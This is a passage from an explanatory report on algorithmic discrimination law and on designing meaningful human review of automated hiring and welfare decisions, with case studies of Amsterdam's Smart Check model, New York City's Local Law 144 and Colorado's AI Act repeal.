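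Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans secured on homes, allows them. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* therefore expects the rule to affect mainly credit cards, car loans and unsecured lending. The article defends the rule as returning to the text of the statute it implements and giving lenders more certainty. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their lawyers argue that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms that come with AI.

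The retreat matters more for software than for most other practices. In The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*, Bradford Kelley, a lawyer who advised a Republican member of the EEOC, explains that AI is more likely to discriminate through disparate impact than by intent. A developer can train a tool on a company's mostly male workforce without intending to exclude women. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, there might be nobody to hold accountable for the result.

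### What private suits and state law still require

Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact, as the applicants in the Workday case are doing. An appeals court recently let a similar claim against a credit union go ahead, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination*. But applicants have lost an agency that could investigate at public expense, which is a serious loss for someone who has only a rejection letter and cannot see how the tool treated anybody else.

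Several states have gone the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, including by using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, in force since October, under which employers can't defend themselves by saying they relied on an AI tool. New Jersey has adopted disparate impact rules that cover automated hiring tools.

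Under California's employment regulations, a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results, according to National Law Review. If an employer finds a gap and does nothing, that can therefore be used as evidence against it, and so can a failure to test.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU and UK

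In European law, "indirect discrimination" occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify it. To be justified under EU law, the practice must pursue a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. The UK's Equality Act 2010 requires the practice to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

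The main difference from the US is that a European employer has to show that it needed the practice it used, whereas an American applicant has to identify a better one. In Europe, if the version with better transcription was available, the employer in the example would have to explain why it kept the old one. European courts also weigh the harm to the group against the benefit to the organisation, so a useful tool can still be unlawful if it does too much harm.

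Claimants in the UK don't have to explain how a tool causes a gap. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Home Office staff had to pass a skills test to qualify for promotion, and ethnic minority and older candidates passed far less often than others, for reasons nobody could explain. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to prove that the test caused the disadvantage, but not why it did. This helps applicants rejected by an opaque model, provided they can get the figures for each group.

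### Corrections that may themselves be unlawful

The quickest way to close a gap is to use a different threshold for each group. In the US, Title VII forbids separate cut-offs and adjusted scores on employment tests if they are based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991, after state employment agencies had ranked job seekers' aptitude scores within racial groups.

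Supporters of separate thresholds argue that a single threshold is not neutral if the same score means different things for different groups. Suppose bad transcripts typically lower scores in group B by four points. Someone in group B with a score of 57 is then as likely to be qualified as someone in group A with 61. Under a common threshold of 60, the second person passes and the first fails, so group B is in effect held to a higher standard.

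Opponents reply that the law protects individuals. An applicant in group A with 58 points would lose to one in group B with 57 and could reasonably ask why. The lower threshold would also give a four-point advantage to some people in group B whose recordings were perfect and who had no problem to correct.

The opponents have the better argument when the employer can identify the fault, because it can then correct the score of everyone with a bad transcript, whatever their group. Their argument is weaker when nobody can find the cause, because the employer has no neutral correction to make and people in group B keep losing interviews.

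The law is less clear on whether an employer may choose between versions of a tool because of their effect on each group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a fire department's promotion exam after seeing the racial breakdown of the results. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that using the exam would make it liable for disparate impact. National Law Review's *Is Disparate Impact Dead?* (2026) notes that Justice Scalia warned of an eventual conflict between disparate impact law and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Critics of disparate impact law could argue that an employer that picks a model for its racial results is doing what the city did.

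But the firefighters had already taken the exam and lost promotions they had earned. The same judgment allowed employers to consider how to design a test so that everyone has a fair opportunity, provided they do so before giving it. An employer therefore faces less legal risk if it chooses the version before scoring any real applicants, keeps group membership out of the inputs, and records job-related reasons for the choice. The current administration may take a stricter view. In mid-2026 the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidance on voluntary affirmative action, though National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Guidance on Voluntary Affirmative Action Plans* (2026) points out that this did not overrule the Supreme Court decisions on the subject.

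UK and EU law also treat separate thresholds by race or sex as direct discrimination in most cases. British employers may favour a candidate from an under-represented group only if that candidate is as qualified as the other candidate.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried nearly every recommended step on Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city gave its code and test results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which describes the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, excluding nationality, gender and age, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. An investigator could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

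The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the people they screened. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications, and staff investigated those it flagged without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version:

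| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model produced worse results for non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and for Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That aim was reasonable, but the measure understates the disparity for people who had done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and 70% more likely among applicants who needed no investigation.

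The city then reweighted the training data. Among non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to those whose files had deserved investigation and more to those whose files had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model learned between investigation and the characteristics non-Western applicants tended to share. Wrongful flags became almost equal by nationality. But the gap in the fourth measure widened, and so did a gap between parents and other applicants that the city had not tried to correct.

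Before the live pilot, the city claimed in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model assessed applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. The pilot, in mid-2023, covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding files that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

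The model probably flagged too many applications because half the cases in its training data were suspicious, whereas few were in the population it was used on. A higher threshold could have corrected that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since 1,600 applications is a small number for this purpose. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, chance could easily produce a 22% difference, but if it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

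Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he could not have justified continuing with a biased algorithm. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Critics had objected to the premise from the start. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect migrant women or other groups defined by more than one trait. He concluded that the project was a fundamentally bad idea, even though the city had used every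 tool of responsible AI.

Some people who worked on the model drew a different lesson. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve it. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Nobody had tried to correct their bias systematically, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

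Groot Wassink was right to drop the model. Its failure at its main purpose, finding the right files with fewer investigations, was reason enough. But Berkers is right that dropping a tool doesn't end the city's duty to the people it was testing. Amsterdam had measured a gap in its human process, which few organisations do, and then did nothing about it.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Amsterdam opened its model to outsiders voluntarily, but New York City has required outside audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation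 per day.

Few employers published anything. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black had found audit results from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a larger search described in *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Those numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The example employer could avoid an audit by stating that its recruiters give more weight to the applicant's work history than to the score. An outsider who found no audit on its website could not tell whether the employer used no tool, used one outside the law's scope, or ignored the law.

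The State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 over the two years to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Three-quarters of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

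The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to study why so few people complain. An applicant who never learns that a tool rejected them can't complain about it, so a regulator that relies on complaints will miss most of the employers that hide their tools.

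Even if every employer complied fully, the law would do little about a gap that an audit found. It sets no minimum ratio, so the example employer could publish its 0.70 and change nothing. If groups A and B were age groups, the gap would not appear in the audit. Publication does give applicants and their lawyers figures they could not otherwise get, which is of some use now that federal agencies have withdrawn. The city could make publication more useful by requiring every large employer, including those that claim to be out of scope, to file a statement that names a person and gives a reason. Failure to file would then be a violation that anyone could see.

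### Colorado's repeal

Colorado tried to require prevention as well as measurement. Its 2024 Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, backed by risk management programmes and impact assessments. The legislature delayed the Act, and xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal on 14 May, weeks before the Act was due to take effect.

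The replacement relies on notices, data correction and human review for individuals, and leaves discrimination to the state's existing laws. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing the law, if a fix is possible.

The case for repeal is partly about cost. Polis criticised the 2024 Act as a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. The case is also one of principle, because discrimination law already covers a biased rejection whether a recruiter or a model caused it. A separate duty for software could also push employers back to human decisions that nobody tests.

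But existing law mostly works after the harm, and only if somebody sues. A rejected applicant can learn from the new notices how the tool figured in their own case, but not how it treated groups A and B. The applicant needs the figures for both groups to prove a disparate impact, and will usually get them only after suing. The 2024 Act would have required the employer to look for the gap before any applicant had to. Colorado dropped that requirement while the federal agencies that might have looked for the gap instead were withdrawing.

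The state could have kept a short requirement to test outcomes by group and dropped the rest of the old Act's paperwork, which may well have been excessive. California's rule on evidence is even less burdensome because it requires no reports, yet it gives employers a strong reason to test and to act on what they find.

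## Designing human review that can change the outcome

Colorado's new law relies on human review to correct individual mistakes, and it defines what counts as "meaningful human review." The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence, have training for the task, know enough about the system to understand its output, and not default to that output. People get this review only if they ask for it after an adverse outcome, but the definition is just as useful for designing the check that the example employer's recruiters make before sending a rejection.

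### From legal phrases to design requirements

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The table matches these abilities to Colorado's definition and shows what the employer can build to support each one.

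| Colorado's definition | Nearest ability in Article 14 | What the example employer builds |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to approve, modify or override | Disregard or reverse the output | A recruiter's "invite" takes effect without a manager's signature |
| Considers the primary evidence | None stated separately | The original recording and application open before anything the tool produced |
| Trained to conduct the review | Stay aware of automation bias | Practice on old files, including some that the tool got wrong |
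| Does not default to the output | Stay aware of automation bias | No preselected answer, and no automatic rejection if a recruiter runs out of time |
| Knows enough about the system | Understand its limits and interpret its output | One page on what the score predicts, what lowers it and where it fails |
| None | Stop the system | A button that holds all unsent rejections until the head of recruitment has looked at the problem |

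Article 14 covers what people are able to do, so a well-designed tool could comply even if the recruiters using it never disagreed with it. Colorado's definition also covers what the reviewer does, which makes it harder to satisfy with software alone.

The test in UK law is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Under the 2025 Act, anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office's 2023 guidance on AI says reviewers should weigh the recommendation against all the available information and have the authority and competence to reject it. That guidance predates the Act, so a British employer should look for a newer version before relying on its details.

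Colorado's implementing rules add more detail, and they changed twice before the state adopted them in November 2026. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required reviewers to be trained in accurate and objective decision-making, the information the tool uses, and the subject itself. It also barred upper management from steering them and required that they be protected from retaliation. The October draft kept the protection from retaliation, according to Mondaq. Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review, Staney reports.

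Business groups thought this went too far. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the Act requires only a trained person with the authority to override. This omits half of the Act's definition, which also includes duties to consider primary evidence, to know enough about the system and not to default to its output. Those duties would bind deployers even if the state had adopted no rules.

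### Checking the tool and checking the case

A reviewer can check whether the tool worked as intended or whether the decision was right. Under the August draft, reviewers were to choose whichever check could change the outcome. In one of its examples, a property company's tool recommends against renewing a lease because the tenant's record includes violations of the rental agreement. The record does not mention that an investigation found the tenant not at fault for some of them. Rerunning the tool would be pointless because it would still lack that finding, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence.

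In another example, a shop's tool refuses someone a store credit card. The reviewer confirms only that the tool worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the cut-off. This check seems inadequate, because the score could be wrong if it includes a stranger's debt, and the reviewer would never find out. It also seems inconsistent with the Act, which directs reviewers to consider the primary evidence where it is relevant and available.

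The example employer needs both checks. If a transcript is garbled, someone can correct it and have the tool score the applicant again. If the tool marked an applicant down for a career break, running it again will give the same score, so a person has to read the application and decide whether the break matters. A recruiter should start with the application because it can reveal either problem, while a technical check can reveal only the garbled transcript.

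### What the recruiter sees, and when

Showing the score first is the fastest arrangement, because a recruiter who sees a 31 knows roughly what to expect and can look for the reason. But that expectation also affects how the recruiter judges everything else. A hesitant answer may sound like incompetence from an applicant who scored 31 and like careful thought from one who scored 80.

If the recruiter records a judgement before seeing the score, the score has not influenced it. That judgement is also the employer's best available evidence against Colorado's presumption of material influence. But the recruiter has to read the whole file without help in deciding where to look. The software should permanently save the first judgement and any change the recruiter makes after seeing the score. If nearly all the changes are towards the score, the recruiters are deferring to the tool.

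If only recommended rejections go to review, a recruiter who knows this can infer the tool's recommendation even when the score is hidden. Adding 720 files that the tool advanced would take another 72 hours a month at six minutes each, and nine in ten files would still be recommended rejections. The employer can at least hide how low each score was. It could then reveal the score only to recruiters who have chosen "invite", who need it to report what the tool got wrong.

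An explanation of the score helps the recruiter find faults. If it lists "gap in employment" as the main reason for a low score, the recruiter can judge whether the gap matters. Colorado requires reviewers to have access to the principal factors behind an output, although developers can keep their source code and model weights secret. A plausible explanation can also persuade the recruiter, even though it only describes how the tool reached its score, so it is safer to show the explanation after the recruiter has recorded a view. Warnings about bad audio or missing pages should come at the start, because they concern the quality of the evidence and don't suggest an answer.

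According to Mondaq, the October draft let reviewers use tools that only summarise, organise, translate or present information, as long as those tools were not automated decision-making technology. The Act's definition of that technology excludes such tools, which suggests that the adopted ban on AI assistance targets tools that score or recommend. Even so, a recruiter who reads only a summary has not considered the primary evidence. An employer could let recruiters use a summary to navigate a long application but require them to open the original before rejecting anyone.

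### Which files go to review

Recruiters can read a file in five minutes, but they need a sixth to write down a reason for their decision. At six minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 applications takes 1,000 hours a month. The table compares this with three narrower options. It assumes that recruiters catch every mistake they see, so its figures for mistakes caught are upper limits.

| Files reviewed | Hours a month | Wrongly rejected people found, of 324 | Wrongly advanced people found, of 176 |
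|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1,000 | 324 | 176 |
| The 6,480 recommended rejections | 648 | 324 | 0 |
| The 2,000 closest to the threshold | 200 | 200 | 130 |
| A random 500 | 50 | About 16 | About 9 |

The threshold row also requires assuming that the 2,000 files include 100 of the wrongly rejected people in each group and 130 of those wrongly advanced.

**Reviewing only rejections** misses all 176 unqualified people whom the tool advanced, so this employer wastes some interviews. A licensing authority could not accept the same gap, because there is no later interview to identify unfit drivers after it issues their licences.

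Reviewing the files closest to the threshold finds 330 mistakes in 200 hours, while reviewing every rejection finds 324 in 648 hours. But reviewing only the closest files misses mistakes that put a score far from the threshold. If a garbled transcript lowers a good applicant's score to 20 points, nobody reviews the file. In this example, the review would leave 20 qualified people in group A and 104 in group B wrongly rejected. The miss rates would fall to 0.8% and 8.2%, but a qualified person in group B would be about ten times as likely as one in group A to be wrongly rejected, compared with three times before the review.

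The employer could reduce this problem by also reviewing rejected applications with known warning signs, such as bad audio or unusual content. Suppose there were 800 of these, including 80 of the remaining 124 wrongly rejected people. The two reviews together would take 280 hours and find 280 of the 324 wrongly rejected people. The other 4,480 rejections would include only 44 more, and finding each one would take about ten hours.

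Despite this serious argument against reading every rejection, the employer should start by reading all 6,480. It can't know these numbers until it has read a large sample of the files it hopes to skip, and a fault that nobody has thought of would show up in those files. In the EU, the unread rejections would also be solely automated decisions. If several months of records show that mistakes are rare in some group of files, the decision owner could move time from those files to the doubtful ones. Giving 1,500 doubtful files ten minutes each would leave almost five minutes for each of the others, with no extra staff.

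A random sample corrects very few mistakes, so it is a poor safeguard for applicants. It is still useful because it is drawn from all applications, including those that every other rule leaves out. The analyst's monthly sample of 500 already serves this purpose.

### When a second reader helps

Recruiters make mistakes too, and they will see far more unqualified applicants than qualified ones. Suppose a recruiter recognises 90% of the qualified people among the 6,480 and wrongly approves 10% of the others. The recruiter would send about 290 qualified people and 620 unqualified people to interview. About two-thirds of the overturned rejections would be mistakes, even though the recruiter judges 90% of the files correctly.

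A second recruiter could review those 910 files in about 91 hours, without knowing the first one's answers. If the second recruiter were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, about 260 qualified people and 60 unqualified ones would remain. The employer would avoid some 550 interviews with unqualified people and lose about 30 of the qualified people the first recruiter had rescued. In practice, the benefit would be smaller because both recruiters watch the same poor recording and will make some of the same mistakes.

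Whether one reviewer's decision in a person's favor should be enough depends on what is at stake. When the decision is whether to offer someone an interview, asking for a second opinion is reasonable. When it is whether to stop someone's benefits, one reviewer's doubt should be enough to continue the payments, because a wrongful stop would harm the claimant far more than a wrongful payment would harm the agency.

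Colorado requires that a reviewer have the authority to override the AI's decision, and a reviewer whose decision counts only if a colleague agrees may not have it. The employer can solve this by letting the first recruiter's decision stand if they still hold to it after reading the second recruiter's reasons. The employer should also send the second recruiter some of the rejections where the first agreed with the AI, since otherwise a recruiter could avoid all scrutiny by rejecting everyone.

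A reviewer's independence from the first decision matters most when an applicant asks for that decision to be reconsidered. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft called for a reviewer who, whenever feasible, had not made the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who had. The example employer has other recruiters who never saw the file. But if the head of recruitment made the original decision, none of the four recruiters qualifies, because they all work in that person's department.

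One option is to use an outside reviewer, which the October draft would have allowed if the contract kept the deployer from influencing individual decisions, according to Mondaq. The employer could complain to the outside firm about late reviews, for example, but not about how many rejections the firm overturned. The fee should be the same whatever the result. A firm that wants its contract renewed may still guess which results the employer would prefer, so the compliance director should hire it rather than the head of recruitment.

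### The effort of disagreeing

Many review screens make it easier to accept the AI's recommendation than to reject it. A recruiter can accept with one click, but to reject has to pick a reason from a list, write a paragraph and notify a manager. With six minutes for each file, a recruiter who is behind schedule can catch up by accepting.

Having a second reader check overturned rejections filters out mistakes better than requiring recruiters to justify them in writing, because the second reader's decision depends on the applicant's file. If two out of three overturned rejections are wrong, requiring a written justification might discourage the weak ones. But it deters correct decisions as much as incorrect ones, and perhaps more, since a recruiter may find it hard to explain why an unusual applicant deserves an interview.

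Both answers should therefore take the same effort. Either way, the recruiter could write one sentence about the applicant, such as "no experience with refrigerated goods, which the job requires". The August draft set a similar standard for replies to people who ask for review, which should give reasons specific to the evidence rather than restate how the tool generally works. One sentence for each of 6,480 rejections is a lot of writing, and it accounts for most of the sixth minute.

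The software's default when a recruiter does nothing matters as much as the number of clicks. If it sends a rejection automatically after three days, a backlog turns into thousands of unreviewed rejections. The letter should wait until someone has read the file, even if the delay annoys applicants. The employer will then notice from the late letters that it has too few recruiters, a shortage that automatic rejections would hide.

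Workload targets can undo these safeguards. Four recruiters together have about 668 hours a month, barely enough for the 648 hours of first readings. Each would read about 77 files a day, about four of them from qualified people. Few people can stay attentive to that task for weeks. Second readings bring the total to about 740 hours, so the employer needs five recruiters, or six allowing for leave and training. The recruiters should alternate review with interviewing or other work.

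The employer should limit the number of files a recruiter may review in a day, and should not reward speed. A minimum time per file is less useful because a recruiter can leave a file open without reading it. Reviewing must also be included in the recruiter's job description and performance goals, because a recruiter appraised only on filled vacancies has little reason to spend six minutes on someone the tool rejected. Staney cites a survey of nearly 5,000 workers in which 59% of those using several AI systems said that managing them had become a meaningful part of their work, but only 24% said it appeared in their job description or performance goals.

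### Signs of a rubber stamp

An inspector can learn a lot in a day about whether a review is real from logs and interviews. For at least three years after a decision, Colorado deployers must keep records that demonstrate compliance. Under the August draft, the record of a requested review should include who the reviewer was and what training they had, when they worked on the file, what evidence and system information they could see, what they decided, and why. The example employer should save the same details for every file its recruiters read.

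No single sign is conclusive, because most of them have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions take less time than the applicant's recording lasts | The applicant lacked a required licence | Read the fastest fifty files |
| Recruiters never open the recordings | They judged from the written application | See whether garbled transcripts still led to rejection |
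| Hardly any recommendations change | The tool is very accurate | Have someone who can't see the results read a sample |
| The same reason appears in hundreds of files | Many applicants had the same gap | Ask the recruiter to explain five of them from the file |
| Recruiters change their first answers mostly to match the score | The score drew attention to something real | Ask what they noticed |
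| Overturned rejections stop suddenly | The developer fixed a fault | Look for a new target or a complaint from a manager that week |
| The system created the letter before the review ended | It was only a draft | Compare the time of sending with the time of the decision |

The last sign is the most serious, because if letters went out before the reviews ended, even careful reviews could not have changed anything.

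Interviews can show whether recruiters feel allowed to disagree with the system's recommendations. An inspector could ask each recruiter to describe the last recommendation they rejected and what happened afterwards. Recruiters who can't remember one, or who remember a manager's irritation, have probably stopped trying to disagree. The inspector could also ask what the score predicts and when it tends to be wrong, then have the recruiter open a file and find the original recording, since a recruiter who doesn't know where the recordings are has not been using them.

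Training materials are also worth checking. Under the October draft, as Mondaq describes it, one factor in judging a tool's influence was whether staff had internal written instructions to treat its output as authoritative. A manual with the instruction "follow the score unless there is an obvious error" makes the score the default, even if recruiters' job descriptions give them discretion.

The quality of a review is a better test than whether it changed the result. A perfect reviewer would overturn only 5% of the example employer's recommended rejections, while the fallible recruiter described earlier would overturn 14%, mostly by mistake. If inspectors rewarded reversals, an employer could satisfy them by having recruiters invite a few rejected applicants at random each week. However, under the August draft a full reversal indicated that the review was meaningful, and the adopted rules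 count decisions against the output as evidence of independence. People at the October hearing disagreed about which test to use, according to Legal 500.

### Whether real review cancels the savings

A manager could object that the employer bought the tool to avoid reading applications, and that a review with six recruiters defeats that purpose. The objection is largely correct about hours, because the tool saves only about 260 a month with two stages of review. That saving might be worth nothing after the licence fee.

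The stronger reason to keep the tool is that it makes different mistakes from the recruiters. Using the same assumptions about how well recruiters judge, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Recruiters alone | Tool, then two stages of review |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of reading a month | 1,000 | About 740 |
| Qualified people missed | About 370 | About 60 |
| Unqualified people interviewed | About 630 | About 240 |

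These results depend on the recruiters recognising qualified people whom the tool missed. If each recruiter recognised only half of them, because recruiters and the tool misjudge the same files, about 240 qualified people would still be rejected. That is fewer than 370, but the advantage is much smaller. A business case based on accuracy therefore needs a test of the recruiters as well as the tool. If the recruiters add nothing, the employer is paying for 740 hours of review without benefit and should change the review or stop using the tool.

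Crenshaw also objects that if the law presumes a score influenced every decision that agrees with it, employers have no incentive to pay for careful review, because they are in the same position without it. But employers can rebut the presumption, and only those that review carefully will have the evidence to do so. The cost of collecting that evidence is a fairer objection, and Crenshaw is right that the state should have published an estimate of what the rules would cost businesses.

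Colorado also takes cost into account by requiring deployers to provide a requested review only where it is commercially reasonable. According to the National Law Review, the factors include the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence. The October draft presumed that review was reasonable where an adverse outcome severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as food, shelter or necessary medical care. A lost interview would rarely qualify, so the example employer would have to weigh the factors.

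An employer would have trouble citing its own staffing as a reason not to offer a second review. If it already pays recruiters to read every rejection, rereading the few that applicants challenge adds little work. If it has no recruiters available because it cut them when it bought the tool, it created the shortage itself. A small firm with 50 applications a month and one part-time recruiter could argue more convincingly that it can't provide an independent reviewer, since nobody else could take a second look. It would have no stronger a case on cost, because reading all 50 applications takes five hours.

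An employer that needs to save more time can reduce the number of unsuitable applications, for example by writing clearer advertisements with the pay, shifts and required licences at the top. If this deterred 2,000 of the 6,332 unqualified applicants, nearly all of whom the tool would have rejected, recruiters would spend almost 200 fewer hours reading and no applicant would lose a fair review.

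## Measuring whether human review improves decisions

A well-designed review can still make decisions worse, because reviewers sometimes reverse correct recommendations. An organisation can only tell whether its reviewers fix more mistakes than they add if it measures both.

### When review does more good than harm

The example employer's tool makes 10,000 recommendations a month, and 500 of them are wrong. Suppose recruiters review them all, catch 40% of the errors and wrongly reverse 2% of the correct recommendations. They would fix 200 mistakes and add 190 (2% of 9,500), so 1,000 hours of reading would leave the employer with 10 fewer wrong decisions.

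In general, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and w the wrongful reversal rate, the share of correct recommendations that they overturn. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

c × e > w × (1 − e)

At an error rate of 5%, correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Human review therefore reduces total errors only if the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch is more than 19 times the share of correct ones they reverse. Reviewers who reverse 2% of correct recommendations have to catch more than 38% of the wrong ones. Reviewers who reverse 6% cannot reduce total errors, because they would have to catch more than 114% of the wrong ones.

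The condition gets stricter as the tool improves. The catch rate must be more than 4 times the wrongful reversal rate if the tool is wrong 20% of the time, and more than 99 times if it is wrong 1% of the time. A review that helped with an early version of a tool can therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

Human review can also reduce mistakes in one group and increase them in another. Among the people the tool turned down, correct rejections outnumber wrong ones by 29 to 1 in group A and by 13 to 1 in group B. A recruiter who is 20 times as likely to reverse a wrong rejection as a correct one would therefore make the number of mistakes fall in group B and rise in group A.

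Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. The recruiter in the earlier example recognises 90% of wrongly rejected people and wrongly approves 10% of the others. That ratio of 9 is below the required 19, so the recruiter adds more mistakes than they fix. But if missing a qualified applicant is four times as bad as wasting an interview, the required ratio falls to 4.75, and the same recruiter does more good than harm. The decision owner should set that weight before anyone measures the recruiters.

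To find out whether human review improves decisions, an organisation has to compare the decisions people make using the AI tool with those the tool makes alone. Many studies instead compare people using the tool with people working without it. That comparison can show that the tool improves people's decisions, but not that human review improves the tool's.

### The European Commission's experiment

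The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

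One group of professionals received no advice. A second had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" tool that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one, but they followed neither very much. Even when a tool's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice and the opposite of automation bias.

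Even this weak influence changed who was successful. Professionals without advice favoured women. The fair tool removed that preference, and the generic tool led to discrimination against women and Italians.

The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but the professionals in it did not simply accept the tools' recommendations. They ignored so much of the advice that they probably reduced the effect of the generic tool's discrimination. They also lost some of the benefit of both tools' accuracy, and most of them would have earned more by always following either one.

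The study's design gave participants little chance to do better. They saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic tool used, and had no CV or recording that might reveal something it had missed. Their pay depended on the applicants' performance, not on fairness. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for more guidance on when to override a tool.

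### Two studies of fairness from 2026

One possible remedy is to warn reviewers about a tool's bias as they make each decision. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 Americans who had no special expertise. The participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came from adjusted COMPAS records, in which Black and white candidates reoffended equally often. Each participant worked alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias, in varying order. The recommendations were simulated and right half the time, and a random-number generator produced the charts.

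When participants worked alone, their parole denial rates for Black and white candidates differed by an average of 27 percentage points. The gap was 19 points with the AI and 14 with the charts. Accuracy stayed at about 60%. The charts did not significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the AI, and they made the system harder to use.

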